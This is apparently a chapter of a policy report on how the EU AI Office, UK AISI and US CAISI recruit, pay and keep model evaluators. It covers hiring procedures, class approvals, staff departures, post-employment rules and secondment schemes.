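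The AI Office could noticeably improve pay for even less. Moving all 38 posts in its safety unit from the bottom of grade 14 to the bottom of AD 8 would add about €1.8 million a year in basic salaries, before allowances and pensions. Some staff already earn more than the bottom of grade 14, so the increase would probably be smaller. Permanent posts would commit the EU to paying staff for much longer than six years, which may be a greater obstacle in budget talks than the salaries.

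## How public bodies recruit, and what slows or narrows the search

A better salary helps only if the candidate is legally eligible for the job and the offer arrives before they accept another. The AI Office and UK AISI differ in whom they can hire and how quickly. The AI Office recruits under the general EU staff rules, while UK AISI has won exemptions from some civil service rules.

### Applying to the AI Office

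Under the European Commission's July 2026 call, machine-learning engineers who wanted one of the roughly 40 jobs that the AI Office hoped to fill in 2027 had to be EU citizens, to have met any military service obligations, and to know one official EU language thoroughly and a second well enough to do the work. *Make a difference* (2026), a Commission notice for legal officers from the same summer, puts those levels at C1 and B2 on the European scale, roughly advanced and upper-intermediate. Most European engineers who grew up with a language other than English and work in English would meet the language requirement, but an Irish engineer who speaks only English would not.

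Applicants had until noon on 8 September to send in a form. They also had to register in a separate database of people interested in contract posts, which the EU's recruitment office runs for all the institutions. When a post opens, staff search the database and may invite the "best matches" to a computer-based multiple-choice test, an interview or both. Applicants must pass the test before they can be hired, but passing does not oblige the Commission to offer them a job. The Commission also reserved the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment, depending on the 2027 budget.

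The legal officer notice says that contract agents at this level have a medical check and show their diplomas before starting a first one-year contract, nine months of which are probation. It also says that only people chosen for interview will hear back. If the office treats engineers the same way, a candidate with another offer cannot tell whether the office has rejected her or has not yet looked at her application.

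### Applying to UK AISI

For technical posts, the AI Security Institute asks for a CV and a short written statement. Candidates then take one or two skills assessments, such as a technical interview or a take-home coding test, and have two to four interviews, including one with the institute's leadership. Recruiters adjust the steps to the role, so they see candidates do something close to the actual job, which they could not see in a general multiple-choice test for EU staff.

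The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for these posts and will sponsor their visas. Policy and operations staff must meet the ordinary civil service nationality rules, for example by holding Commonwealth citizenship or indefinite leave to remain in the UK.

Security vetting further reduces the pool of candidates. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, a standing notice for its cyber and autonomous systems team, requires every recruit to pass a criminal record check and a baseline clearance before appointment. It also states a strong preference for people eligible for a counter-terrorist check, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK. The highest level of clearance usually requires ten. An engineer who moves from Toronto can start in a post without these residence requirements, but may have to wait two years to join tests that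 use secret information about hostile groups.

### Class Approvals

British law would normally slow the institute's hiring. Section 10 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires the civil service to appoint people on merit after fair and open competition. According to the Civil Service Commission (2024), the independent regulator of civil service recruitment, this rule ensures that departments get the best candidates. Section 12 lets the Commission exempt appointments from the rule if the needs of the civil service justify it, or if the exemption allows the civil service to take part in a government employment scheme.

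The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions* lists ten kinds of exempt appointment, including temporary staff, secondees and people with highly specialist skills. Departments can make many temporary appointments of up to two years on their own authority, but they need the Commission's approval in advance if the post is at director level (the second pay band of the senior civil service) or pays as much as a director's post. Some of UK AISI's engineers earn a director's salary without holding that rank, so the institute would have to make a separate case for each of them unless it had some other arrangement.

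A Class Approval is the Civil Service Commission's advance approval for a set number of such appointments, all of a defined type, before the department has chosen the people. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how this came about. In 2024 the institute's parent department argued in a business case that the team had to start work quickly to meet an urgent strategic goal, and that it needed AI skills the department could not find elsewhere in government. The Commission allowed a small number of appointments as a pilot, with conditions on the type of role and on the selection process, which had to include technical and behavioural interviews.

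The institute then had to report regularly on how it used the permission. Once the regulator was satisfied with those reports, it raised the number of appointments allowed and has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations. The Civil Service Commission (2025) reported ten class approvals across government in 2024–25. One of them let the Ministry of Defence bring in Australian secondees for up to five years to learn about nuclear submarines.

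The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) gives some idea of how UK AISI uses the route. It names 33 people whose appointments departments reported between April and October 2025. Fifteen went to UK AISI, all on 24-month temporary appointments. They included research engineers, software engineers, a senior research scientist and the heads of testing and alignment. The other 18, at the Foreign Office, the competition regulator and elsewhere, were all secondees, so UK AISI was the only body on the list that used the permission to hire its own staff. The list leaves out lower-paid recruits and people whose names departments withheld, so it does not show how many of the institute's staff were hired this way.

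The department needs fresh approval to extend a temporary appointment beyond 24 months, and to make the person permanent it must use a merit-based process that the regulator has accepted. The short term is a particular problem for a recruit from abroad, who, because of the residence rule, may become eligible for a counter-terrorist check just as the appointment runs out.

Keeping such exemptions rare protects open competition, which gives people without contacts a chance and makes it harder for ministers to give jobs to allies. After several appointments following the 2024 general election drew public interest, the Civil Service Commission reviewed the exemptions that departments had granted themselves that July and August. It was largely satisfied, but found that some appointments lacked a proper justification or a reason for their length. The risk of favouritism seems small for a research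 engineer who has passed a coding test and several interviews. It is greater for heads of teams, because their selection depends more on judgement and they go on to choose other staff.

In this account, the regulator is also describing its own success. It quotes Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology adviser, as saying the process let the institute compete for sought-after people, but does not report how many weeks the process saved or how many candidates would otherwise have left.

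### How long hiring takes

According to the Civil Service Commission, the people UK AISI wanted to recruit were used to a process in which "application to onboarding is normally carried out in one week". The Commission does not give a source for the figure, which is hard to believe as an average because most people in senior jobs must give more than a week's notice. It may be more accurate for the time from first conversation to offer. The figure describes what candidates expect, not the institute's own process, which includes two skills assessments and four interviews that would be difficult to fit into a week even before the security checks.

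Neither UK AISI nor the AI Office publishes an average time to hire, but dated announcements give some indication of how long the AI Office takes. Its first call for technology specialists closed on 27 March 2024. The guide *The AI Office is hiring*, on the Future of Life Institute's website artificialintelligenceact.eu, told applicants to expect interviews from late spring to autumn, and Euronews reported that the first recruits might start from autumn. On 12 December, more than eight months after the call closed, the European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024) still described that round as "undergoing recruitment".

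| Search | Began | Known result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office technology specialists, first round | Applications closed March 2024 | Still under way in December 2024 | More than 8 months for the last recruits |
| AI Office technology specialists for 2027 | Applications closed September 2026 | Posts expected during 2027 | About 4 to 16 months |
| Head of the AI Office's safety unit | Vacant from June 2024 | Appointed December 2025 | 18 months |
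| AI Office lead scientific adviser | Applications closed December 2024 | Appointment known by August 2026 | Up to about 20 months |
| UK AISI technical staff | Not published | Not published | Unknown |

Some people in the first round probably started much sooner than the last ones. In September 2025, Transformer reported that the usual process took "several months". Permanent posts take longer. EU auditors found that the recruitment office had failed to cut its open competitions from 15 months to 6, according to The Brussels Times' *EU institutions need to improve workforce management, says new report*. The slow competitions lead departments to rely on temporary staff, as the AI Office does. They also weaken the case for solving the AI Office's pay problem through permanent posts, at least in the short run.

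### What a vacancy costs

The effect of delay on a team is easy to calculate if hiring runs at a steady pace:

vacant posts = hires per year × years to fill each post

A public body that hires 50 people a year and takes six months to fill each post has an average of 25 empty posts (50 × 0.5). If it took one month, it would have about four. At 40 working weeks a year, the body loses 1,000 person-weeks a year to 25 empty posts, slightly more than the 960 needed to test 20 models in four risk areas in the earlier example.

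More posts stay empty when chosen candidates drop out. Suppose a third of them take another job before they can start, and each time the search starts over. The average post then needs one and a half searches, or nine months, and the number of empty posts rises from 25 to between 37 and 38. An employer can begin a search before the previous person leaves, and can avoid most of the added delay by having a good second choice waiting. The AI Office's database could help in the same way if the people in it are still looking for work when a post opens.

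If 40 new posts at the AI Office each stayed empty for eight months after the money arrived, the office would lose about 27 person-years of work and some of the money would go unspent. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a British government unit that builds AI tools for civil servants and belonged to the same department as UK AISI, is an example of such underspending. Fudzilla's *UK's AI 'hit squad' can't hire enough staff* (2025), citing the Financial Times, reports that i.AI spent £5 million of its £12 million budget in 2024–25 and had 46 staff in June 2025, where ministers had promised 70. The department first attributed the underspending mainly to delays in recruitment, then said it did not recognise claims of hiring problems.

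### The AI Office's missing leaders

The formula treats all posts alike, but an empty post at the top of a team can delay hiring for the others. When the AI Office opened in mid-2024, it had filled all its senior posts except two, the head of the AI safety unit and the lead scientific adviser. In *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024), Agence Europe did not expect an announcement about either before the summer. These were the senior posts most directly concerned with testing models. According to the job advertisement quoted by Euronews, the adviser would focus particularly on "the testing and evaluation" of general-purpose models, working with the safety unit.

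Both posts were still empty in September 2025, a month after the EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect. Risto Uuk told Transformer that some candidates for the office had taken other jobs while they waited, but the article did not give a number. Uuk works on EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. The article also reported that pressure to balance the 27 nationalities slowed hiring and shrank the pool of candidates.

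In its notice for legal officers, the European Commission encourages applications from citizens of 14 member states that are underrepresented on its staff, including Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden, but says it hires on merit and reserves no posts for any country. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, thought the pressure for national balance was an "implicit political desire" and doubted that any firm rule existed. An unwritten preference can still delay a decision if managers look for one more candidate from an underrepresented country, though outsiders can't measure how often they do.

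In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, Petropoulos and Reddel, researchers at the Center for Future Generations, urged the Commission not to give the adviser's job to one of its own officials. They argued that strong scientists want to work for a leader whose knowledge they respect, so a weak appointment would make every later search harder. This is plausible, and it means the long vacancy may also have deterred scientists who never applied and so don't appear in any record of withdrawn applications.

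The Commission has now filled both posts. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, reported in December 2025 that the safety unit had its first head, with two decades of experience in digital policy. By August 2026 the office also had its scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* describes his field as the verification and control of stochastic systems, which means checking mathematically how systems with random behaviour will act. He comes from outside the Commission, as the two think-tank researchers had wanted. The office still needs the people it hires below him to know how large language models are trained, because that is not his published specialism.

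Neither appointment shortens the procedure for an ordinary candidate. The July 2026 call kept the database, the test and the one-year contract that the office had used in 2024. But it combined technical, legal and support jobs, which may let managers fill several posts from the same applications.

### Hiring and cuts at CAISI

Ordinary hiring at US federal agencies has some of the same faults. An agency advertises a post, ranks the applicants, gives preference to military veterans and, with few exceptions, appoints only US citizens or nationals. Where candidates are scarce or the need is critical, it can seek direct-hire authority, which lets it skip the ranking and the veterans' preference. In December 2023 the Office of Personnel Management granted this authority across government for several kinds of AI job. NIST could therefore hire some technical staff for the centre quickly, although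 direct hiring does not remove the pay ceiling or the citizenship rule.

Limits on hiring can stop an agency from recruiting even when its hiring procedure is quick. In January 2025 President Trump froze most federal civilian hiring, and he later extended the freeze until mid-October. In February he told agencies to plan to hire no more than one employee for every four who left. Both orders had exemptions, including for national security, but agencies had to argue for them.

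That winter many agencies also dismissed probationary staff, who have the weakest legal protection because they recently joined or changed jobs. A body about a year old has an unusually large share of them. Press reports in February 2025 said that NIST was preparing to dismiss close to 500 probationary employees and that the AI centre could lose many of its staff. It is unclear how many the centre lost, and its small budget would have limited its growth in any case. But the dismissals made a job there look less safe to candidates who were also considering a non-profit evaluator, because new recruits have the least protection.

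### Did Britain hire faster because it paid more?

Between late 2024 and August 2025, UK AISI grew by up to 12 people a month, while the AI Office grew by about three. UK AISI also pays its technical staff more, so many people infer that higher pay explains its faster growth.

The make-up of the institute's staff weakens this explanation. Almost two-thirds were not technical, and most of these probably received ordinary civil service pay without the technical allowance, so the institute filled most of its posts without much of a pay advantage. The AI Office grew slowly across all its units, even those that hire lawyers and policy officers, for whom an EU salary is attractive.

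Part of the reason may be that the AI Office had fewer posts to fill. The EU budget limits how many people it can recruit, so slow growth could equally reflect late funding or candidates turning down offers. UK AISI, by contrast, started with funding and a mandate to build a team immediately. Even so, its recruitment is intermittent. In November 2026 its careers page listed no openings under technical roles, although the October Budget had just promised it more money.

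Nationality probably matters more for technical jobs. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European technology policy think tank, told Transformer that the pool of AI experts with EU citizenship is "very small". Since Brexit, a British researcher without EU citizenship cannot normally work for the AI Office, although a French researcher can work for UK AISI.

EU staff law allows exceptions to the citizenship rule, but using one can provoke political opposition. In 2023 the Commission tried to use one to appoint Fiona Scott Morton, an American economist at Yale, as its chief competition economist. French politicians, including President Macron, objected to giving the job to an American who had advised large technology companies, and she withdrew within days. An American or British engineer from a frontier AI company would face much the same objection at the AI Office, whose work includes investigating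 those companies.

Pal also pointed out that European experts who stay in Europe tend to live in cities such as London, Paris or Amsterdam. UK AISI can recruit from Google DeepMind or a London university without asking anyone to move, while the AI Office's jobs are all in Brussels.

The work also differs. Uuk noted that many people at UK AISI can concentrate entirely on advanced models and do not work within a regulatory system. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, told Transformer that its founders had freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy so that it could act like "great startups within government". He has an interest in saying so, but the Class Approvals are independent evidence that the institute got special treatment. The experience of i.AI suggests that being a British government AI team in London was not enough by itself. However, i.AI paid an average of £67,300, close to UK AISI's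 lowest technical salary, so comparing the two cannot separate the effects of pay and procedure.

An example with invented numbers shows how these factors combine. Suppose 400 suitable people worldwide would consider a job testing models for a government. If 30 percent are EU citizens and half of those would live in Brussels, 60 remain. If a third of them take another job during the hiring process, 40 remain, and if half of those accept the salary, the AI Office can hire 20. If higher pay led three-quarters to accept, the office could hire 30. It could also hire 30 at the original salary if the process were quick enough that nobody dropped out. Opening the jobs to every nationality, with nothing else changed, would raise the number to about 67.

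The real shares are unknown, and they affect one another, since a candidate with a good salary offer may wait longer for it. But pay can influence only people who are eligible and still available, and on the public evidence it is one of several causes of the British lead. It probably matters most to senior engineers with offers from companies. The AI Office could do much better with other recruits by testing and interviewing them before their posts are funded, and by keeping them informed about their applications.

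## Why evaluators leave, and what turnover does to a team

A public body that recruits well can still fall behind if its evaluators soon leave, because each departure starts another slow search. The usual measure of turnover is the attrition rate, the share of staff who leave in a year. UK AISI, the AI Office and CAISI do not appear to publish an attrition rate or average tenure for their evaluators.

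Staff totals do not show how many people left. UK AISI had about 90 technical staff in August 2025 and just over 100 by around June 2026. A team can grow from 90 to 100 in a year with 10 hires and no departures, or with 37 hires and 27 departures, equal to 30 percent of its starting staff.

### The arithmetic of turnover

The basic formula is:

next year's staff = this year's staff × (1 − attrition rate) + hires

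A team of 100 that loses 30 percent of its staff a year needs 30 hires to stay the same size, and one that loses 50 percent needs 50. If the extra money in the October 2026 Budget paid for about 40 more technical staff at UK AISI, the institute would need 70 hires to grow from 100 to 140 within a year at the lower attrition rate and 90 at the higher one.

The formula treats a new recruit as the equal of the person who left. In practice the post is empty for a while, and the recruit then has to learn the tools, the test suite and the threat. Suppose each of these takes six months. A body with 100 posts would settle at the following levels:

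| Attrition rate | Filled posts | Hires a year | Empty posts | New staff still learning | Fully productive staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 90 |
| 30% | 87 | 26 | 13 | 13 | 74 |
| 50% | 80 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 60 |

Both six-month periods are assumptions, and AI agents may shorten the second by explaining old code to newcomers. Under these assumptions, the team loses about a year of one person's work each time someone leaves, not counting the time colleagues spend on interviews and training.

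A team can also lose experience while its headcount stays level. Take 100 people who all have at least two years' service, and suppose the body replaces every leaver immediately. At 30 percent attrition, 70 of the original 100 remain after one year and 49 after two. The share with two years' service then stays at about 49 percent, because recruits reach the two-year mark as fast as longer-serving staff leave. At 50 percent attrition, the share falls to 25 percent. Computer Weekly reported that Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the House of Lords, said 12 months in AI is equivalent to three generations of frontier models. By his count, only a quarter of the team with 50 percent attrition would have worked through the last six generations.

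These figures assume that everyone is equally likely to leave, which isn't true of staff on fixed-term contracts. In a team of constant size, the annual attrition rate is one divided by the average length of service in years. If UK AISI put all its technical staff on 24-month appointments with no extensions, it would lose 50 percent of them a year, and nobody would ever have more than two years' experience there. If it extended half of them for another two years, the average stay would be three years and attrition would fall to 33 percent. The AI Office's six-year limit on contract agents implies annual attrition of at least 17 percent once the first recruits reach it.

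Bad luck matters more than averages to a small team of specialists. If a team has four biologists and 30 percent annual attrition, the chance of losing two or more of them in a year is about 35 percent, compared with about 5 percent at 10 percent attrition. This assumes people decide independently, but colleagues sometimes leave together, as some did at UK AISI in 2026.

### Departures at UK AISI

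Nitarshan Rajkumar, one of the institute's founders, left the civil service in August 2024 after two years as a policy adviser, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). Since then the institute has lost much of its original scientific leadership.

Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that he was leaving for family reasons, to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area. He called the job his favourite to date. He would start a non-profit there for research on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) and continue to advise the institute. He had left Google DeepMind in December 2023 to join AISI as a research director, started work in April 2024 and later became chief scientist. AISI's *About* page still listed him in that role in June 2026, and by November its *Careers* page listed him as a former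 chief scientist, so he served a little over two years.

Clark (2026) reported in June, in *Import AI 461*, that researchers from the institute's Alignment Team had joined with Timaeus, a group that works on alignment theory, to found a non-profit called Sequent. Its founders include Irving and two other members of the team. The non-profit, now called Resolution, hopes to employ 40 to 80 people within two years, so it will be trying to recruit some of the same researchers as the institute they left.

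The departure of Yarin Gal, a machine-learning researcher, is harder to date. AISI listed him as a research director in March 2025 but did not name him among the institute's leaders on the June 2026 page, so he probably left the post between those dates. The careers page later described him as a former research director. The University of Oxford's *Yarin Gal* lists him as an associate professor and the head of a research group. Neither that page nor AISI's *Yarin Gal*, an old profile that still lists his former title, gives a date or reason for his departure.

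Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, has reduced her role but not left. From August 2025 she split her time between the institute and 10 Downing Street, where she advised the Prime Minister on AI, according to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025). On 23 September 2026 the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that she would step back from both full-time posts at the end of the month "due to personal circumstances". She became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

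The institute has also changed directors twice. Oliver Ilott was director in March 2025. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Adam Beaumont, former chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him on an interim basis. Henry de Zoete was in charge by September 2026, and in November he and Nate Burnikell signed a letter to the Prime Minister as the institute's directors.

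At least four of the six leaders that the institute listed in March 2025 had left or stepped back from their main roles 20 months later, a rate of almost 50 percent a year. Six people are far too few to estimate attrition among the engineers who run the tests, and leaders often change when a new organisation matures or a government changes. But after these departures, the institute depends on staff below the top, good records and former leaders who are willing to advise for much of its early knowledge.

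### Departures at the AI Office and CAISI

Transformer found from public LinkedIn posts that at least two people left the AI Office for UK AISI in 2025, the only known departures from the office. Friederike Grosse-Holz, who had worked on evaluations at UK AISI, moved the other way, to the AI Office's safety unit. If both leavers were among the 27 technology specialists the office recruited in 2024, it lost at least 7 percent of that group in a year. The true rate could be much higher, because the count excludes people who went elsewhere or did not announce their move. When people move between the two bodies, governments as a whole keep the skill, but the AI Office still has to fill the post.

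CAISI's leadership has been much less stable. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. In April 2026 Collin Burns lost the job within days of getting it. According to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the administration removed him after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took over about a week later and resigned in July. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reported that the Commerce Department gave no reason. But *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that a department official indicated both sides had understood the appointment as interim from the start. Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent agency NIST, became acting director alongside his existing job and still held both positions in November.

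The changes may extend below the director. On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would work under the heads of its science and cyber offices. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. If the transfer goes ahead, the government will keep their skill, but the centre may have less of it for daily testing. In November, ABC News carried an Associated Press report that the centre had "experienced departures", without saying how many or from which jobs. The centre has perhaps 33 staff, so five departures in a year would be about 15 percent of them.

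### Reports of stress at UK AISI

On 22 September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several UK AISI employees had taken sick leave because of stress and were receiving counselling. According to a summary by the South Korean broadcaster SBS, the report relied on unnamed sources. They described low morale and burnout, and blamed the stress on tight schedules for testing models before release and on alarm at how quickly the technology was spreading and improving. A Ukrainian summary by Babel adds that four people described the effect of the testing deadlines.

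A former AISI researcher told the newspaper that specialists in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry were especially shaken. They had seen models find flaws in code that people had missed and design viruses that do not exist in nature. A former employee also criticised the institute itself. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, this person said that believing one is working on the world's most important problem can produce a very stressful and sometimes toxic culture and management style.

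None of these three summaries includes a response from the institute. They give no number beyond "several", and in an organisation of about 250 people some stress-related sick leave would be normal in any year. The report is therefore reasonable evidence that some evaluators were struggling, but not that the institute has an unusually high rate of illness or that any of those on leave later resigned.

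The complaint about schedules is believable because the report appeared during the rush of new models that September and October. Sick leave makes such a period worse because the remaining specialists must do their absent colleagues' work by the same release date. If two of a team's six cyber testers are on leave, the other four must each do 50 percent more work to finish on time.

### Weighing the possible causes

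The named departures offer little direct evidence that evaluators leave over pay, though it is the most obvious explanation. Irving and Leung gave family or personal reasons. Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at UK AISI, works for a US non-profit, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. But few people say they are leaving for money, and senior leaders with savings may be the least affected by a low salary. Financial regulation provides better evidence. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found from the career histories of American bank regulators that more of them left for the private sector during booms. AI companies are in a very large boom, so public testers should expect something similar.

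Fixed-term contracts are the only cause of departures that also affects people who are happy in their jobs. Most of UK AISI's 24-month appointments from 2025 will end during 2027, and an engineer who has heard nothing about an extension six months before the end date would be sensible to look for another job. The AI Office's six-year limit cannot have forced out any of its first specialists yet, because none started before 2024, but the one-year first contract could still unsettle people who have just moved to Brussels.

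Judging by the Financial Times report, workload probably contributes to stress at UK AISI, and the institute's duties are still growing. After de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), the Prime Minister said that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. He also offered its expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Parliament also wants the institute's time. In September the Business and Trade Committee complained that a meeting it had requested in July was still unconfirmed after almost two months. New money does not immediately relieve existing staff, because they have to interview and train the recruits.

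Alarm about the technology is harder to separate from workload as a reason for leaving. It could drive people out, but it is also a reason many of them joined. Moving to an AI company would not relieve it either. The Financial Times described similar distress at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and counted more than 12 senior researchers who, over a two-year period, had left those companies after voicing concerns about safety. Some of them may be the experienced people a public tester wants to hire.

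CAISI clearly lost a director to politics in April 2026, and Burns's removal gives anyone who has worked at Anthropic a reason to hesitate before applying. The evidence that politics drives evaluators out is weaker in Britain. The government broke up the institute's parent department in July 2026, and Tarassenko warned peers that an organisation of that kind takes 12 months to settle. But none of the named leavers has publicly blamed the reorganisation, and Irving and his colleagues had announced their plans before it happened.

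Career limits may matter too, although there is little evidence to measure their effect. UK AISI's pay scale stops at £145,000, and a researcher who wants to lead a larger programme may find more opportunity elsewhere. Irving's account partly contradicts the usual complaint about bureaucracy. He thought that friction with government had eased as the institute produced results, and he praised it as a place for researchers early in their careers, though he was also trying to recruit his successor and so had a reason to be generous. He admitted that he had once underrated how much useful safety research people can do outside AI companies. The growth of well-funded non-profits gives government scientists another place to do it.

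On the public evidence, politics is the best-supported cause of departures at CAISI, and expiring contracts are the most predictable risk to retention at UK AISI. Outsiders cannot tell whether pay or workload causes more departures among ordinary evaluators. Each body could let them judge this without identifying anyone, by publishing how many technical staff left each year, how long they had served and what kind of employer they joined.

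### The rules on leaving for a company

An evaluator who leaves for an AI company brings knowledge of its rivals' unreleased models and of the government's own tests. Britain, the EU and the United States all restrict such moves, but none has a general ban on evaluators joining companies whose models they have tested.

In Britain, the Business Appointment Rules apply to the most senior officials for two years after they leave and usually to others for one year. Technical staff at UK AISI would need permission to take a new job if, for instance, they had dealt repeatedly with the new employer or seen commercially sensitive information about its competitors. Both are likely for people who test frontier models. For most grades the department decides, and it can impose a waiting period or limit what the person may work on. The system has long had a reputation for weak enforcement. The committee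 that advised on the most senior cases could not punish anyone who ignored its advice. In October 2025 the government abolished the committee and gave its work to other bodies.

Article 16 of the EU Staff Regulations requires former staff to tell their institution about any new job they take within two years of leaving. If the job relates to their last three years of work and could conflict with the institution's legitimate interests, the institution can forbid it or attach conditions. The rule also applies to contract agents, including the technology specialists at the AI Office.

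American law mainly restricts lobbying by former officials. They may never represent a company before the federal government on a specific matter, such as a particular contract or investigation, that they worked on personally and substantially. Senior officials also may not lobby their old agency for a year after leaving. A former CAISI tester could still join a developer immediately and help prepare its models for government tests, as long as someone else spoke to the government. Serving officials must withdraw from matters that affect a company once they start discussing a job with it.

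### The case for stricter rules, and its cost

People who favour stricter rules worry most about what happens before an evaluator leaves. A tester who hopes to work for a developer may go easy on its model. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied American patent examiners, who are also technical staff judging companies' claims. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), they reported that examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and that this leniency extended to other prospective employers. Leniency would be hard to spot in a capability evaluation, because a tester could stop trying to improve the model's score a little early and nobody would know whether the model had reached its limit.

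Confidentiality is a second worry. UK AISI gets its access to models by agreement, and Anthropic would have reason to share less if the person who found weaknesses in its safeguards could join OpenAI the next month. In a case outside the institute, Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, took a job at Anthropic while intending to remain chair of a public research funder. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) calls the job a "global lobbying role". Chi Onwurah, the committee's chair, called the arrangement a clear conflict of interest and asked ministers what safeguards they had put in place. Clifford was not an evaluator, but the dispute shows that such a move can quickly damage confidence in a public body.

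One model is the American banking law that bars an examiner who led the supervision of a particular bank from working for that bank for a year after leaving the regulator. Congress passed the rule in 2004 after the lead examiner of Riggs Bank took a job there. It restricts examiners fairly little because they can still work for thousands of other banks. The same rule would be far harsher for an evaluator who has tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, since it would rule out most of the employers who pay for that skill.

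A strict rule would make recruitment harder. Someone who earned £110,000 for two years at UK AISI and then had to spend a year without pay would average about £73,000 a year over the three years. Candidates who already accept a large pay cut might accept this too, but others would go straight to a company or a non-profit. The rule might even keep out the people it is meant to control, those who expect to build a career in industry.

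The government could pay people during the waiting period. If 30 technical staff left UK AISI each year and 10 of them went to AI companies, a full year's salary for those 10 would cost about £1.1 million, less than 2 percent of the institute's £66 million budget. A tester's knowledge goes out of date as new models replace old ones, so three or six months might be enough in most cases. Ministers would also have to enforce the wait through employment contracts, because a voluntary rule would mainly hold back the most scrupulous people.

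Some movement to companies is useful. A former evaluator who joins a developer knows what a strong test looks like and can argue for one before the model reaches any outside tester. Former colleagues in government gain a contact who understands their questions. The prospect of an industry job can also make officials stricter, because it rewards them for mastering their field. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi found that more regulators moved to the private sector in periods of intense enforcement, which fits this explanation better than the idea that officials trade leniency for jobs. A red-teamer probably improves his job prospects most by breaking a company's safeguards, since that is the skill the company wants to hire.

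That argument is weaker for an AI Office official who decides whether a developer's documents are good enough, because a future employer may value that official's friendliness more than their skill. It also depends on what the company does with its recruits. One former evaluator among thousands of employees may have little say over a launch date, and companies can learn good practice from published methods and joint tests without hiring anyone. A sensible rule would therefore require every evaluator to report any approach from a developer and stop work on that developer's models at once, but reserve longer waiting periods for people who decide compliance cases or know the most about rival systems.

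## Secondments and fellowships

Specialists can work for a government testing body for a year or two through a secondment or fellowship. On a secondment, the specialist remains employed by another organization. A fellowship usually comes with its own stipend and training, and a private donor sometimes funds it. Both can get around the low salaries and slow procedures that hinder permanent recruitment, but they also bring in people who have another employer's or funder's interests to consider.

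| Scheme | Employer during the stay | Who pays | Length | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU seconded national experts | Home employer | Home employer, with allowances from the Commission | 6 months to 4 years, exceptionally 6 | Return to the home employer |
| UK AISI loans and secondments | Home employer | Terms not public | 12 to 24 months in 2024 | Return, or apply for another post |
| US Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Usually the home employer | Agency and home employer agree a split | Up to 2 years, extendable to 4 | Return to the home employer |
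| US Tech Force | Federal agency; some managers also keep their company jobs | Federal agency | 1 to 2 years | A company job or another federal post |
| Horizon Fellowship | Depends on the host | Horizon, from donations | Usually 6 to 12 months, at most 2 years | Usually another policy job |

The organisations behind these schemes do not appear to publish how many participants tested frontier models, or how many of those testers stayed in government.

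### National experts at the AI Office

The European Commission calls staff on loan from other employers "seconded national experts". Its *Rules on the secondment to the Commission of national experts* (2008) normally require the employer to be a public administration or an intergovernmental body that has employed the expert for at least a year. The Commission can also accept experts from universities and non-profit research organisations case by case. An engineer from a company would need exceptional permission from the commissioner responsible for staff.

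The home employer keeps paying the expert's salary, and the Commission adds a daily living allowance. In 2023 the Brussels rate was €157.35, according to the European Environment Agency's *National expert allowances 2023* (2023). Because the Commission pays it for weekends too, it comes to about €57,400 a year, with up to €888 a month more for people from distant cities. The daily allowance alone roughly equals the basic salary of a new contract agent at the AI Office. For a university researcher in Spain or Poland, who would also keep their home salary, a secondment could easily pay better than a job at the office.

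Experts assist officials and cannot manage a team or make commitments for the Commission. An expert could run a capability evaluation and write up the result, but only the Commission can approve it. Before the posting starts, the department describes the planned work, and the expert and the employer confirm in writing that they know of no conflict of interest. Experts must keep what they learn confidential and need security clearance if the department's work requires it. An expert who has stayed four years must normally wait six years before returning.

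In May 2024 a head of unit in the Commission's personnel department asked member states for 20 experts for the new AI Office (Charalambous, 2024). The request was for six technology specialists, seven legal officers and seven policy specialists, initially for one year. The Commission does not seem to have announced how many arrived. Six more technical people would make a difference to a safety unit of about 40, but the call was for the whole office.

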